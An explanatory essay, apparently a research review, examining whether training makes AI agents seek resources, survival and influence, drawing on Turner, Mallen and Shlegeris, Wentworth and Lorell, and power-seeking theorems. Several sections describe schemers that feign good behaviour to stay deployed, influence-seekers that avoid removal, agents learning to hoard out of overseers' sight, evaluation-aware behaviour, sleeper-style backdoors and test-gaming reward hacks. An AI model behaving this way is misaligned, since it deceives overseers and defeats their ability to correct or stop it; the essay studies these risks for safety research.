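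Turner makes a related argument in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, where "psychology" means anything that affects how an AI chooses its next action. He argues that the world determines which plans can work, but not which plan an AI chooses. He illustrates this with a hallway that has apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. A person with a few minutes to spare cannot get both fruits, whatever they think or want, but which door they take is up to them. Similarly, suppose a dangerous plan has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has a 60% chance. The 30-point gap, which Turner calls the alignment tax, is a fact about the world, but whether the AI accepts the lower odds depends on its psychology.

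One commenter compared the problem to two containers of gas joined by a sliding door. In principle, someone could move the door so precisely that most of the gas ended up on one side. This never happens, and a good explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are so uneven. Likewise, if nearly all the plans that achieve some very hard goal are dangerous, that might be a good first explanation of why an AI picked a dangerous one. Turner accepts that training AIs hard for success may by default make them choose dangerous plans. But this is a claim about the effect of training, so people who rely on planning to explain the danger also have to explain what training produces.

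### What training selects for

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the most developed answer to that question. Mallen and Shlegeris treat a motivation as a pattern that favours actions expected to produce a certain result. To judge how well a motivation will fare in training, they trace the effects of its actions. For example, good code passes tests, which leads to reward, which gives the motivation more influence on what the AI does after release. A motivation is "fit" to the extent that its actions cause it to have this influence.

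Apart from kludges, which are patchworks of motives that each apply in their own contexts, they describe two kinds of motivation that could be as fit as possible. A fitness-seeker wants reward or selection itself, while a schemer wants something that selection makes possible later. For example, a schemer that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the distant future would perform well in training because it could do little about paperclips unless the company deployed it.

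Planning and reward-seeking have an advantage over narrow habits because they apply everywhere. When an agent enters an environment where it has no useful habit yet, it may still know what would score well. If it aims to score well, it then takes the right action, and training strengthens that aim. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with how language models learn from text. Each document trains a model a little to reproduce that document and a little to use general patterns such as grammar. Every document strengthens the general patterns, so they end up accounting for much of what the model learns.

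The piecemeal argument relies on the same effect to turn a habit that is useful on many tasks into something general. But the effect favours whatever works on the most tasks, and gaining power does not help on all of them. Suppose extra resources raise the chance of passing from 50% to 70% on six tasks out of ten, while on the other four, gathering them takes time and lowers the chance from 50% to 40%. An agent that never gathers extra resources passes 50% of the time, and one that always gathers them passes 58% of the time. An agent that wants to pass gathers them only where they help, so it passes 62% of the time. Training would strengthen a desire for resources over indifference to them, but it would strengthen the desire to pass even more.

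Mallen and Shlegeris make this point in a footnote, writing that a motive such as gathering resources in coding environments is not maximally fit on its own and has to combine with others. But the size of its disadvantage depends on the tasks. If extra resources help on 95 tasks out of 100 in the example above, the agent that always gathers them passes 68.5% of the time and the agent that wants to pass succeeds 69% of the time, so training would hardly distinguish between them. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect training to stop well short of the best possible behaviour, and they give weight to the tendencies a model starts with from pretraining. A love of power could therefore survive even though it isn't the fittest motive.

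By contrast, an AI whose final goal was power in the distant future would be a schemer, and it could perform as well in training as an AI that wanted paperclips. The model therefore allows for an AI that wants power for its own sake, but it gives no reason to expect that goal rather than any other long-term goal. The choice of goal would also make little difference to how dangerous the AI was. Mallen and Shlegeris expect any schemer to seek long-term power once the company deploys it, because power helps with nearly all long-term goals.

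### Fitness-seekers or schemers

Unlike a fitness-seeker, a schemer has to keep in mind that it wants reward only as a means to another goal and should drop reward if a better route appears. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen points out that the AI may never use this reasoning during training, since reward is always the right thing to pursue there. The unused reasoning may then fade, leaving an AI that simply wants reward. However, there are far more possible long-term goals than ways to be a fitness-seeker, which might make schemers more likely. A commenter on the behavioral selection model objected that such counting proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn.

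In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that the natural prediction is for models to learn to grab short-term reward, not to develop the ambitious long-term goals that convergent power-seeking requires. If he is right, the planning account of power-seeking is also much weaker, because an AI that cares only about its score on the present task has little use for power that lasts beyond that task.

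How much power a reward-seeker would want depends on how long it thinks its episode is. In an example from Redwood Research, an AI that receives its reward after building one training environment is unlikely to have time to disempower anyone first. If it instead treats its whole deployment as one episode with one reward, taking control becomes a more plausible way to secure that reward. *Fitness-Seekers* also describes influence-seekers, which will give up reward to remain the AI that does the work. Developers could accidentally produce them by repeatedly removing AIs that visibly chase reward, since an AI that avoids notice is harder to remove.

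Mallen qualified the model in May 2026, writing that it leaves out how an AI's own reflection changes what it wants, which might turn out to be the dominant cause of its motives. He compared AIs with people, whose motives owe a great deal to culture as well as natural selection, and expected AI motives to keep changing during use as AIs gain better memory and ways to communicate. In another 2026 post he argued that an AI with largely benign motives could develop dangerous ones during deployment, and called this the most plausible route to consistent hostility in the near future. These points don't restore the piecemeal argument, but they mean that an account based only on what training rewards, including Turner's and Mallen's own, may miss where the dangerous motives come from.

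### Which tests and remedies would work

The accounts differ once power no longer helps with the task, and the table sets out what follows from each.

| Situation | General drive | Planner that serves only its task | Reward-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra resources make success more likely | Takes them | Takes them | Takes them | Takes them |
| Short task; the agent knows the resources are useless and that it will lose them at the end | Still takes some | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them |
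| Useless for the task, but the agent can keep them and expects nobody to notice | Takes them | Leaves them | Leaves them | Takes them |
| Developers offer high reward for harmful conduct that would lead them to withdraw the AI | No clear prediction | Depends on its instructions | Accepts | Refuses, so as to stay in use |

The second situation is the best test for a general drive, because the drive is the only one of the four that gives the agent a reason to act. An agent that leaves the resources alone could still fit any of the other three, so the test can't show that an agent is safe. The test also works only if the agent believes what it is told about the resources. Redwood Research calls the offer in the last row an "honest test", and it has the same weakness, because an AI may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train against whatever it does.

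If the danger is a drive built up by training, changing the training should reduce it. Developers could penalise agents for taking more than they need, or stop rewarding them for doing so on most tasks. These changes would help less with an agent that plans, because it can work out the value of a spare machine without ever having been rewarded for acquiring one. For such an agent, Nanda's constraints on the goal matter more, as do shorter tasks and narrower permissions.

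Developers can address reward-seeking by changing the reward or what the AI has to do to get it. They can make the scoring harder to cheat. They can also use inoculation prompting, which rewrites the training instructions to permit whatever the scoring rewards, so that an AI that simply follows instructions is no longer at a disadvantage. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes giving an AI the harmless things it wants, so that it has no reason to get around its developers to obtain them. Satiation suits an AI that wants a high score on its present task. It would probably fail with a general drive for power, because there may be no amount of power that satisfies it.

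Schemers are the hardest to train away, because they behave well whenever they think it will help them stay in use. Some developers might try to discourage ambitious motives by grading how an AI works instead of what it achieves. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, this would not make schemers any less fit, since a schemer would also meet the new standard in order to stay in use.

Real AIs may well have a mixture of these motives, and a weak drive for power could then matter more than its strength suggests. Redwood Research considers a fitness-seeker that also cares slightly about long-term power. In an honest test it would still take the reward, because it wants that more, so the test would not reveal its wish for power. But if it could weaken its developers' oversight at little risk to its score, reward-seeking would give it almost no reason to choose either way, and the small preference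 for power could decide what it did.

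## The view that the habits stay tied to their tasks

An agent that hoards machines on coding jobs, guards its cash in a trading simulation and tries to win over a buyer's colleagues might do none of these things when a charity asks it to run an office. People who think habits stay tied to their tasks in this way give different reasons. Some argue from what it means to want something as a means to an end, some from how few kinds of reward developers use, and some from the fact that developers punish hoarding when they see it.

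### Subgoals that come with limits

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, imagine a baker whose only goal is to make one chocolate cake. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But the kitchen has no cocoa powder, so the baker has to go out and buy some, and melting the oven or smashing the eggs along the way would ruin the plan. Nobody has to give the baker a rule against smashing eggs, because the baker wants the cocoa only to make the cake.

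The same reasoning limits how much cocoa the baker buys. Suppose the baker has $20 and needs $6 worth of cocoa and $9 worth of butter. Spending more than $11 on cocoa would leave too little for the butter. A baker who wants cocoa for the cake stops at $6, while one who wants cocoa for its own sake spends the whole $20. Likewise, an agent that reserves machines to repair programs should stop when another machine would use up time or money that the repair needs.

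In Wentworth and Lorell's second example, the baker is a chef whose final goal is the long-term success of a restaurant, and baking a cake for a customer is now only a subgoal. The chef doesn't know what people will order tomorrow, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients or damage tools that any dish might need. Other chefs work in the same kitchen, so the chef puts the eggs back where they will look for them, or tells them where the eggs are. They point out that this behavior looks a lot like corrigibility, the AI safety term for an AI's readiness to let people understand, correct and stop it.

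The restaurant analogy also gives a different picture of instrumental convergence. Nearly every dish needs clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about one cake might grab all three at the start. A chef who bakes the cake for the sake of the restaurant leaves them free for colleagues and wipes down a counter when there is time.

So far the chef is considerate only towards people with the same final goal, and might harm a taxi driver in another city. Wentworth and Lorell then suppose that most goals in the world depend on the same few things, as most dishes do. An agent that avoided interfering with those things would mostly stay out of everyone's way, whatever they wanted. They suggest that the AI may then not need a final goal at all. Even its highest goals could be like the goal of buying cocoa, with the same built-in limits. They have no experiment to support this,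 but they propose training a system to solve problems together with many copies of itself in a fairly general environment and seeing what sort of goals it learns.

Max Harms, who works on corrigibility, agreed with part of this. He wrote that pursuing money is fine until it tramples the ends it was supposed to serve, so an agent has to be able to call off its own subgoals. But on his account, the limit comes from the final goal. The baker stops at $6 because the baker still has the cake in mind, and an agent without such a goal has nothing to stop it. Harms predicted that an AI with only convergent subgoals would turn the universe into "batteries/black holes, computers, and robots".

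Wentworth replied that the limits would allow it to do so only if people and other agents could usually still pursue their own goals afterwards. Harms then restated the idea in a form that Wentworth accepted. Someone building paperclip factories can protect the larger aim by checking each step against it, or by keeping to local, reversible changes that rarely ruin anything. Only the first method requires having the aim, so an agent without a final goal would have to rely on the second. Harms doubted that this would work, because limits loose enough to permit ordinary work tend to have loopholes, and limits without loopholes tend to keep the agent from acting. He preferred an AI that stops and asks a person when a step looks unusually hard to reverse.

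Other commenters found cases where the limits fail even among people with a shared goal, and cases where they never apply. A head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation blocks every other chef's subgoals, and may be right to do so. In policing and war, the purpose of a plan is to defeat someone else's. The agent that learned to gather allies did so in a negotiation, which also has opposing sides, so the restaurant is a poor guide to that habit.

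A further problem, which matters more for the piecemeal argument, is that training may strengthen a habit without the reason for it. Wentworth and Lorell describe an agent that knows why it wants the cocoa it buys. If the agent always had exactly $6 to spend, it never had a chance to overspend, so training never strengthened anything that would make it stop buying. A schemer's unused reasoning may fade in the same way. Ngo and colleagues add that a goal with fewer restrictions, such as "follow instructions" rather than "follow instructions in English", may be simpler for a network to represent. "Get more machines" may likewise be simpler than "get more machines until this job is safe".

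Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore holds for an agent that still works out its subgoals from a larger aim, but the piecemeal argument is about an agent that no longer does. This also suggests that a habit would keep its limits on tasks where hoarding hurt the agent's performance. For example, an agent that sometimes failed because it had spent its budget on spare machines would have learned something about when to stop buying them.

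### A motive for each kind of reward

Habits could also stay narrow because narrow habits are enough to earn a high score. Mallen and Shlegeris describe kludges, or patchworks of motives, which at their best earn as much reward as any single goal could. Their coding agent could have one motive to pass the tests, including the mistaken ones, and another to please the second model. Since each motive has to work only in its own area, it may not be a goal in the ordinary sense. A fixed rule or rote pattern, such as reserving a machine whenever the instructions mention a test suite, would be enough.

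A motive can be confined in two ways. A sparse motive is always present but rarely has anything to act on. For example, an AI that always wants to pass mistaken tests will show it only when there are mistaken tests to pass. A context-dependent motive is absent outside its context. If only the coding tasks offered spare machines, an agent with a sparse wish for machines would look tied to coding all through training, but it would start hoarding as soon as a charity's office software offered it some, while an agent with a context-dependent wish would not. Both would have the same training record, so nobody could tell from that record that a habit is tied to its task. Context-dependent motives do exist, since Anthropic researchers have produced a model that cheats when it writes code and behaves well in conversation.

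The case that training produces a patchwork of narrow motives depends on how many kinds of reward developers use. Mallen and Shlegeris think it highly plausible that developers use only a handful, in which case one motive for each kind could earn all or nearly all of the available reward. The number of tasks matters less, since ten thousand programming problems that all use unit tests may create little more than one incentive. Narrow motives are also faster, because a reflex takes less computation than reasoning about reward or a distant goal. But this favours the patchwork only slightly, because a model that seeks reward could use the same reflexes and override them when they stopped working.

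Mallen's *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) predicts that an AI that cheats only because of a patchwork of motives tuned to its training tasks is "unlikely to generalize to competently pursuing highly unprecedented strategies", because it would have no motive that applied to the new situation. Redwood Research similarly argues that motives attached to rote patterns are less dangerous because they are less ambitious and are coherent only in the usual circumstances. Narrow habits don't guarantee safety, though. Mallen and Shlegeris note that some patchworks would include a motive for taking over the world once the opportunity arose.

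### How much variety it takes

The main reason to doubt that a patchwork of local habits would last is that a general aim of scoring well has an advantage in new environments. That advantage ends once the agent develops a local habit for the environment, so whether it is enough to displace the patchwork depends on how quickly the agent develops those habits.

*Physics of RL* treats this as a race. On each attempt the agent either reasons about what will earn reward or relies on skills specific to the environment. Its expected score is

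score = p × s + (1 − p) × h

where p is the chance that it reasons about reward, s is its average score when it does, and h is its average score when it relies on local skill. As long as s is higher than h, training raises p. Meanwhile practice raises h. If h catches up first, p stops growing and the agent is left with a patchwork. If reasoning about reward wins, the agent has a general motive.

Variety affects the result when the reasoning carries over between environments and the local skills don't. Each extra environment then makes p grow faster but doesn't change how fast h grows. *Physics of RL* uses the term "critical diversity" for the smallest number of environments at which the general motive wins.

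A simplified version of the calculation gives a feel for it. Suppose there are N environments, that reasoning about reward carries over fully among them, and that s stays above h by a fixed gap g until the local skills mature after T updates. With a learning rate a, each update raises the log-odds of p by

a × N × p × (1 − p) × g

While p is small, this is the same as lowering 1/p by about a × N × g per update. Reasoning about reward therefore becomes common after roughly 1/(p₀ × a × N × g) updates, where p₀ is the value of p at the start. For the general motive to win, this has to happen before update T, so N has to be larger than about

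1 / (p₀ × a × g × T)

If the learning rate is 0.01, the gap is 0.5 and the local skills take 2,000 updates to mature, the general motive needs about 10 environments when the agent starts out reasoning about reward in 1% of attempts. It needs about 100 when the agent starts at 0.1%, and about 1,000 at 0.01%.

These figures are invented, but *Physics of RL* reports the same kind of relationship. Its simulations covered 1 to 10,000 environments that differed in difficulty and in how much they had in common. The less inclined the agent was to reason about reward at the start, the more environments it took for that reasoning to prevail. The thresholds can't be applied to real training, because the simulations were scaled to put them in a convenient range. The post proposes measuring the relevant quantities in small language models first, on the grounds that a real training run is too complicated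 to test the assumptions one at a time.

So a patchwork of separate habits can persist across any number of tasks if those tasks involve few kinds of reward or if local skills mature quickly. A general motive develops only if there are enough environments to pass the threshold and the reasoning it relies on carries over to new tasks better than local skills do.

Some evidence suggests that networks can store a lot of local detail. A commenter on the behavioral selection model cited research showing that larger language models can repeat a larger share of their training documents word for word, although they also learn more general patterns.

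A footnote in *Physics of RL* extends its reasoning to any pattern that helps on enough of the training tasks, such as seeking power as a means to other ends. But a wide variety of tasks should favour an aim of passing the test more than hoarding, because hoarding hurts on some of them. Variety therefore counts against the view that habits stay tied to their tasks, but it supports the view that training produces reward-seekers more than the view that it produces a general drive for power.

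### Penalties that push the other way

Developers don't reward every attempt to gain resources. If an agent reserves forty machines for a small job and someone notices the bill, the developers will probably repair the environment or score such behavior lower. They also train their systems to accept correction and shutdown. The same action then earns reward on some tasks and a penalty on others. In the toy model of carry-over described earlier, nothing carried over when the rewards and penalties balanced exactly.

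Penalties might also change how the agent plans. An AI that kept losing points for plans that involved taking too much might stop coming up with them, much as most cashiers never work out how they would rob the till. It could even have goals its developers would dislike and never think of power as a way to achieve them.

The habits would stay tied to their tasks only if the AI had an odd gap in its thinking. An agent able to run a company has to know what money and allies can do, but it would have to ignore this whenever they would help with a goal outside that task. Cashiers need no such gap to leave the till alone, because they have a job to lose and usually a conscience, so robbing it rarely fits with what they want. An AI without comparable reasons would hold back only out of a habit of not considering what else money and allies could do for it.

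Another objection, from Ngo and colleagues, is that penalties may teach the agent to seek power discreetly or where nobody is checking, because seeking power often helps earn reward and overseers can only penalise what they notice. Suppose that hoarding machines raises an agent's chance of passing a task from 50% to 70%. A pass is worth 1 point, and overseers take away 1 point if they notice the hoarding. If they notice open hoarding 60% of the time, it changes the average score by 0.2 − 0.6, a loss of 0.4. If they notice hoarding spread across several accounts only 10% of the time, it changes the score by 0.2 − 0.1, a gain of 0.1. Training would therefore discourage open hoarding but encourage spreading it across accounts. To discourage both, the penalty would have to be more than 2 points, or more than 20 if the agent reduced its chance of being noticed to 1%.

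Two learning systems came to pass a check without doing what it was meant to test. In one case, human judges rewarded a simulated robot for grabbing a ball, and it learned to hold its claw between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grabbing the ball. In the other, digital organisms in an evolution experiment came to recognise when they were being evaluated, stopped the unwanted behaviour during the test, and resumed it afterwards. Neither system was seeking power, and the organisms evolved by selection, not through the kind of training language models go through.

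If penalties worked this way, hoarding would still be tied to a particular context, but that context would be a lack of supervision. Such a habit is worse than one tied to coding, because any new task may include unsupervised moments.

Ngo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained language models to behave well during training and badly once the date in their input showed that training was over. Later safety training often failed to remove the bad behaviour from the largest models. This is good evidence that a habit tied to one context can survive penalties given in another, but not that a habit would become tied to a context without anyone intending it.

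Whether an agent learns discreet hoarding also depends on what it tries first. Mallen and Shlegeris consider an AI that developers catch cheating in some crude way early in training. After a few penalties, it might never try that kind of cheating again, and so never discover the subtle version that would have been rewarded. In the example above, suppose the agent hoards openly 9 times for every time it hoards discreetly, and its network represents both only as taking extra machines. The average effect of taking extra machines is then 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.35, so training discourages both. Discreet hoarding would increase only if the network already represented it separately.

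This creates a difficulty for anyone who thinks training builds a general drive for power. The more readily a reward for hoarding spreads from one task to another, the more readily a penalty for hoarding should spread too, so they have to explain why penalties would carry over less. Ngo and colleagues partly answer this by noting that overseers can penalize only the hoarding they see. Pretraining supplies another part of the answer, because a language model has been trained on many accounts of people who hide what they take, and may not need trial and error to learn to hoard unnoticed.

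Mallen and Shlegeris warn that developers who keep finding bad behaviour may end up training against something very close to their own tests. That could give the AI a new drive to behave well in tests, or make it better at recognising them. Penalties therefore work best at keeping habits narrow if they come early and developers keep some of their tests out of training.

### What only this view predicts

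Suppose the charity's new office job is unlike anything in training, spare machines and friendly board members would help, and the agent has permission to seek both. Either a general drive for power or good planning would lead the agent to seek them. An agent with only task-bound habits would seek them no more than it would have before reinforcement learning, when it had only its imitation of human writing to guide it.

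Researchers could also keep the job the same and change only how it looks. They could give the agent the charity's accounts first as a software project with tests to pass, and then in a series of emails from a trustee. In both versions, they would tell it exactly what a spare machine would be worth. An agent with a drive for power or a capacity for planning should treat the two versions about the same, while an agent with a habit learned on coding tasks should hoard machines only in the first.

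If habits stay tied to their tasks, AI misbehaviour should remain a collection of separate tricks as training grows more varied. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) reports that current systems insert expected answers into their code to pass tests, train on test data and play down problems in their work. It describes this misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", which fits the prediction, but also as increasingly similar to fitness-seeking, which doesn't. If that trend continues, it will be evidence against task-bound habits. It will support the reward-seeking account rather than a general drive for power, since none of these tricks involves an AI collecting power it has no use for.

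## Do most training tasks reward gaining resources, staying in operation and gaining influence?

Turner's third step, that many tasks involve seeking power, is hard for outsiders to check because developers publish little about their training environments. Researchers have instead mostly studied the subject mathematically, and have proved that power helps with most of the goals an agent could have. These proofs don't show that power helps with most of the tasks developers set, and the few public descriptions of those tasks give more mixed evidence.

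### Power and most possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, imagine an agent that moves between states, each of which gives it a reward. A reward function lists the reward for every state and stands in for the agent's goal. They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

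Here R(s) is the reward in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, where γ has the same role as in the formula for an action's return. E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front turns the total into roughly an average reward per step.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork where the left path leads to one end state and the right path to three. Once the agent reaches an end state, it stays there and collects that state's reward on every step. The four rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and no other state gives any reward. The highest reward is equally likely to be at any of the four end states, so the right path is best three times in four. The formula also gives the right path a higher value, because the agent can choose the highest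 of three random numbers there, which averages 3/4, instead of having to accept a single one, which averages 1/2.

The argument doesn't depend on random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be handed out in 24 ways, and the 10 ends up on the left in only 6. Turner and colleagues proved that something similar holds whenever the options on one side contain a copy of those on the other. Shutdown is the extreme case, because it is a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other places to end up. A patient agent would therefore avoid the ghost under most reward functions, though few of them resemble the game's real score.

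The best action for most goals can be one that leads to less POWER. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has a case in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the first action is best for only a third of reward functions. Numbers like these arise if one route reaches three end states and another reaches two of the same states sooner. An agent then takes the slower route only when the end state missing from the faster route is the best of the three.

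Perfect play is also a strong assumption, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops it. Its result depends instead on whether changing a decision procedure's settings, such as its reward function, changes the outcomes it brings about. Suppose Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and values these at 10, 5 and 0. It chooses death. If death swaps values with either fruit, it chooses that fruit instead. Each setting that leads to death therefore has two counterparts that lead to survival. In general, if every setting that leads to one kind of outcome has n separate counterparts that lead to another kind, the second kind results from at least n times as many settings. This covers agents that learn by trial and error as well as perfect ones, but not a rule that makes the same choice whatever its settings.

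Turner and Tadepalli then treat a whole training process as the decision procedure. DQN, an older algorithm, never got out of the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so rewards outside that room could not affect what it learned. Go-Explore, which explores far more widely, eventually solved the game, so changing the reward could train its agents to go almost anywhere in it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training algorithms become easier to redirect as they improve, and will therefore produce power-seeking agents under most reward functions.

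Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit what the agent did in training. They assume that the agent acquires one of these goals at random and then enters an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or carry on. The agent never visited the states it can now reach during training, so swapping the rewards among them doesn't change how well a goal fits training. For every goal that favours shutdown, n goals that fit training equally well favour carrying on, where n is the number of new states that a patient agent could keep returning to. At least n out of every n + 1 of these goals therefore avoid shutdown, or 90% if n is 9.

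Krakovna and Kramar's proof assumes, among other things, that the agent learns a goal, cares a great deal about the distant future, and can't get back from the new situation to any state it knew in training. The result also supports the piecemeal argument less than it seems to, because it depends on training having left the agent's preferences about the new states open. In the piecemeal argument, training has already given the agent a preference for power, which it takes into the new situation. Krakovna and Kramar's agent has a reason to survive only because survival serves whatever goal it happened to learn, as in the planning account.

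### From possible goals to actual tasks

These theorems cover many possible rewards in one fixed world, whereas developers build many different worlds and deliberately choose the reward for each. In the fork example, if a developer always puts the desired result at the left end, going right is never rewarded, although three quarters of all possible reward functions would favour it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

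Many coding tasks resemble the left-hand path, because the reward comes from reaching the single state with no way out. The agent scores by handing in finished work, which ends the episode, so an agent that kept its options open forever would never score.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow doubts that random goals favour power even in theory. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly selected desires. If Sia only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or developing new technology would just delay the delivery. In a single choice between two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. When Sia faces a series of choices, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that lead to further choices, but this is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette,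 with a one-in-six chance of dying, and face the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so other things being equal she will probably play.

Part of this depends on letting Sia care about everything, including how she reached a result. Gallow thinks that assumption is right for the real world, but a training task is usually narrower. A unit test gives the same score however the agent arrived at the code, so in this respect the simple fork describes a training task better than it describes life. Extra options can then do no harm as long as getting them uses up nothing that matters to the goal. On the milk errand, getting them takes time, and speed is part of the goal.

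The forum post *a prince a pauper power panama* offers a common-sense reply to such doubts. A prince can put on rags whenever he likes, but a pauper can't become a prince at will, so being powerful almost never works against anyone. This is a good argument that having power is harmless to its holder, but it doesn't account for the time, steps or money that gaining power usually uses up in training tasks.

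*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, partly defends the thesis. In his model, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers every prospect the other does and some besides. He proves that an agent with unknown goals will more often than not choose the situation with more power. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then which option gives more power depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one of them three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and likes all the others equally does better by ruling that one out, which gives it a 100% chance of a good result instead of about 92%. An agent that likes only one outcome does better by making that one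 more likely, which gives it a 25% chance of a good result instead of 11%.

Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict most about agents that have a good chance of near-total control, and much less about agents surrounded by strong rivals. In training, an agent would then have a stronger incentive to seek power in a game it can win outright than in a negotiation with someone who can walk away. Influence raises a further difficulty, because a negotiator can gain by giving up options. A car buyer who credibly commits to paying no more than $5,000 would be weaker if power were measured by counting options, but may get the car for that price from a seller who would otherwise have held out for more.

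Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behavior by counting the states it can reach. Suppose someone replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave, each consisting of something harmless like counting sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem the agent should tend to go there. If it would, developers have an easy remedy for agents that resist shutdown. If the agent would instead avoid Dreamland because it amounts to shutdown, then the number of states doesn't predict what agents do.

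The best reply is that people give agents goals concerning the world outside Dreamland, such as repairing a program, and every state in Dreamland is equally useless for those goals. This is reasonable, but it relies on knowing something about the goals, which the theorems were supposed to do without. Thorstad also points out that the original model includes neither training environments nor the learning of values. For example, he prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most ways of reordering his preferences would favour a crime, but he wouldn't be any likelier to commit one. Krakovna and Kramar do model training to some extent, but they still pick at random among the goals that fit it, whereas an agent that learned to help people on familiar streets may well do so on an unfamiliar one.

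Developers write down the goals of training tasks, so anyone who can see a task's rules can work out what it rewards without counting possible goals.

### When each habit pays

A habit can raise an agent's score only if the agent can act on it, the benefit arrives before the episode ends, and the benefit exceeds any score lost by acting on it. These conditions apply differently to gaining resources, staying in operation and gaining influence.

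A task can reward staying in operation only if the episode can end early, and the size of that reward depends heavily on the task's length. Suppose an agent runs a simulated shop that earns the same amount each day and has a 1% chance of closing permanently at the end of each day. Over a year, the shop will trade for about 97 days on average. If a cash reserve cuts the daily risk to 0.1%, the average rises to about 306 days. Even if keeping the reserve costs 5% of daily earnings, the agent ends up with almost three times as much. In a five-day simulation, the reserve raises the average only from 4.90 trading days to 4.99, and the 5% cost more than cancels the gain. Training would therefore encourage the agent to keep a reserve in the year-long task but discourage it in the five-day one.

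A task rewards gaining resources when the agent is short of something and can get more. A coding agent with a time limit may do better with a second machine. But if its budget and machines reset after each episode, it has no reason to take more than the current job could use. An agent competing with others for a shared pool of machines may also have to take what it needs before they do.

A task can reward gaining influence only if its score depends on how another party reacts. This is true of negotiations and of tasks in which the agent depends on other agents or a simulated customer, but not of a maths problem with an automatic check. When a second AI model grades the work, the agent can also gain by winning over the grader, even on a task it otherwise does alone.

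The table sets out what to expect from the rules of different kinds of task. These are inferences from the rules, not measurements.

| Kind of task | Gaining resources | Staying in operation | Gaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem with an automatic check | Only by reasoning at greater length | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Coding task in a sealed container | Pays if time or computing power is short | Pays only as avoiding crashes; finishing ends the episode | Pays if a model grades the work |
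| Errand in a simulated shop or office | Usually hurts if the agent takes more than the errand needs | Rarely matters | Can pay with a simulated customer |
| Simulated business over months or years | Pays, and may itself be the score | Pays if bankruptcy ends the run | Pays with suppliers, customers and rivals |
| Game against other agents | Often pays | Pays if a player can be knocked out | Pays if players can form alliances |

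So it's doubtful that most tasks reward all three, but the piecemeal argument may not need most tasks to do so. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 tasks and can't gather extra resources on 700 of them. On 200 tasks, extra resources raise its chance of passing by 20 percentage points, and on the other 100 they lower it by 10. Only a fifth of the tasks reward gathering extra resources, but the habit still raises the average chance of passing across all 1,000 by 3 points, because the tasks where it's impossible do nothing to discourage it.

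If the agent could gather resources on the 700 tasks after all, and doing so wasted enough time to lower its chance of passing by 5 percentage points, the average effect would turn slightly negative. Small losses on ordinary tasks therefore matter as much as large rewards on unusual ones, and a list of environments that reward power would not settle the question. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot tell the tasks apart.

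### What developers have said about their tasks

Short problems with checkable answers made up much of the reinforcement learning that developers described in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its R1 models largely on problems in fields such as mathematics and coding, with simple rules to check the answers. A model that only writes out its reasoning and an answer cannot reserve machines or win anyone over. The one resource it controls is the length of its own reasoning. The answers of R1-Zero, a version trained without examples to imitate, grew steadily longer during training. This is a small case of training rewarding the use of a resource, but the model was using an allowance it already had. Whether such training changes behaviour elsewhere needs to be tested on copies of a model saved at different points in training.

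Agents that use tools can take a wider range of actions. *Let It Flow* (2025) gives the most detailed account here of how such agents are trained. It is a technical report on ROME, an open-source agent that a joint team built using Alibaba's cloud. The team drew on more than 20,000 software repositories to produce about 76,000 task instances and records of agents working on them. A typical programming instance includes a task description, a fixed computing environment, and unit tests. The team also built a simulated online shop from real product catalogues, as well as simulated file and billing systems, and had language models play the users.

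Few of these tasks appear to reward any component of power-seeking. Each one runs in its own sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on network access, so a machine or file that the agent set aside during one task would be of no use in the next. In the simulated shop, the team checked whether the products the agent bought matched the request, so an agent that bought more than the customer wanted would probably fail. The team also checked successful runs for redundant operations before using them as training material, which discourages habits that add unnecessary steps. The agent has some scope to influence the simulated users, but a customer who wants a particular product has little to offer it.

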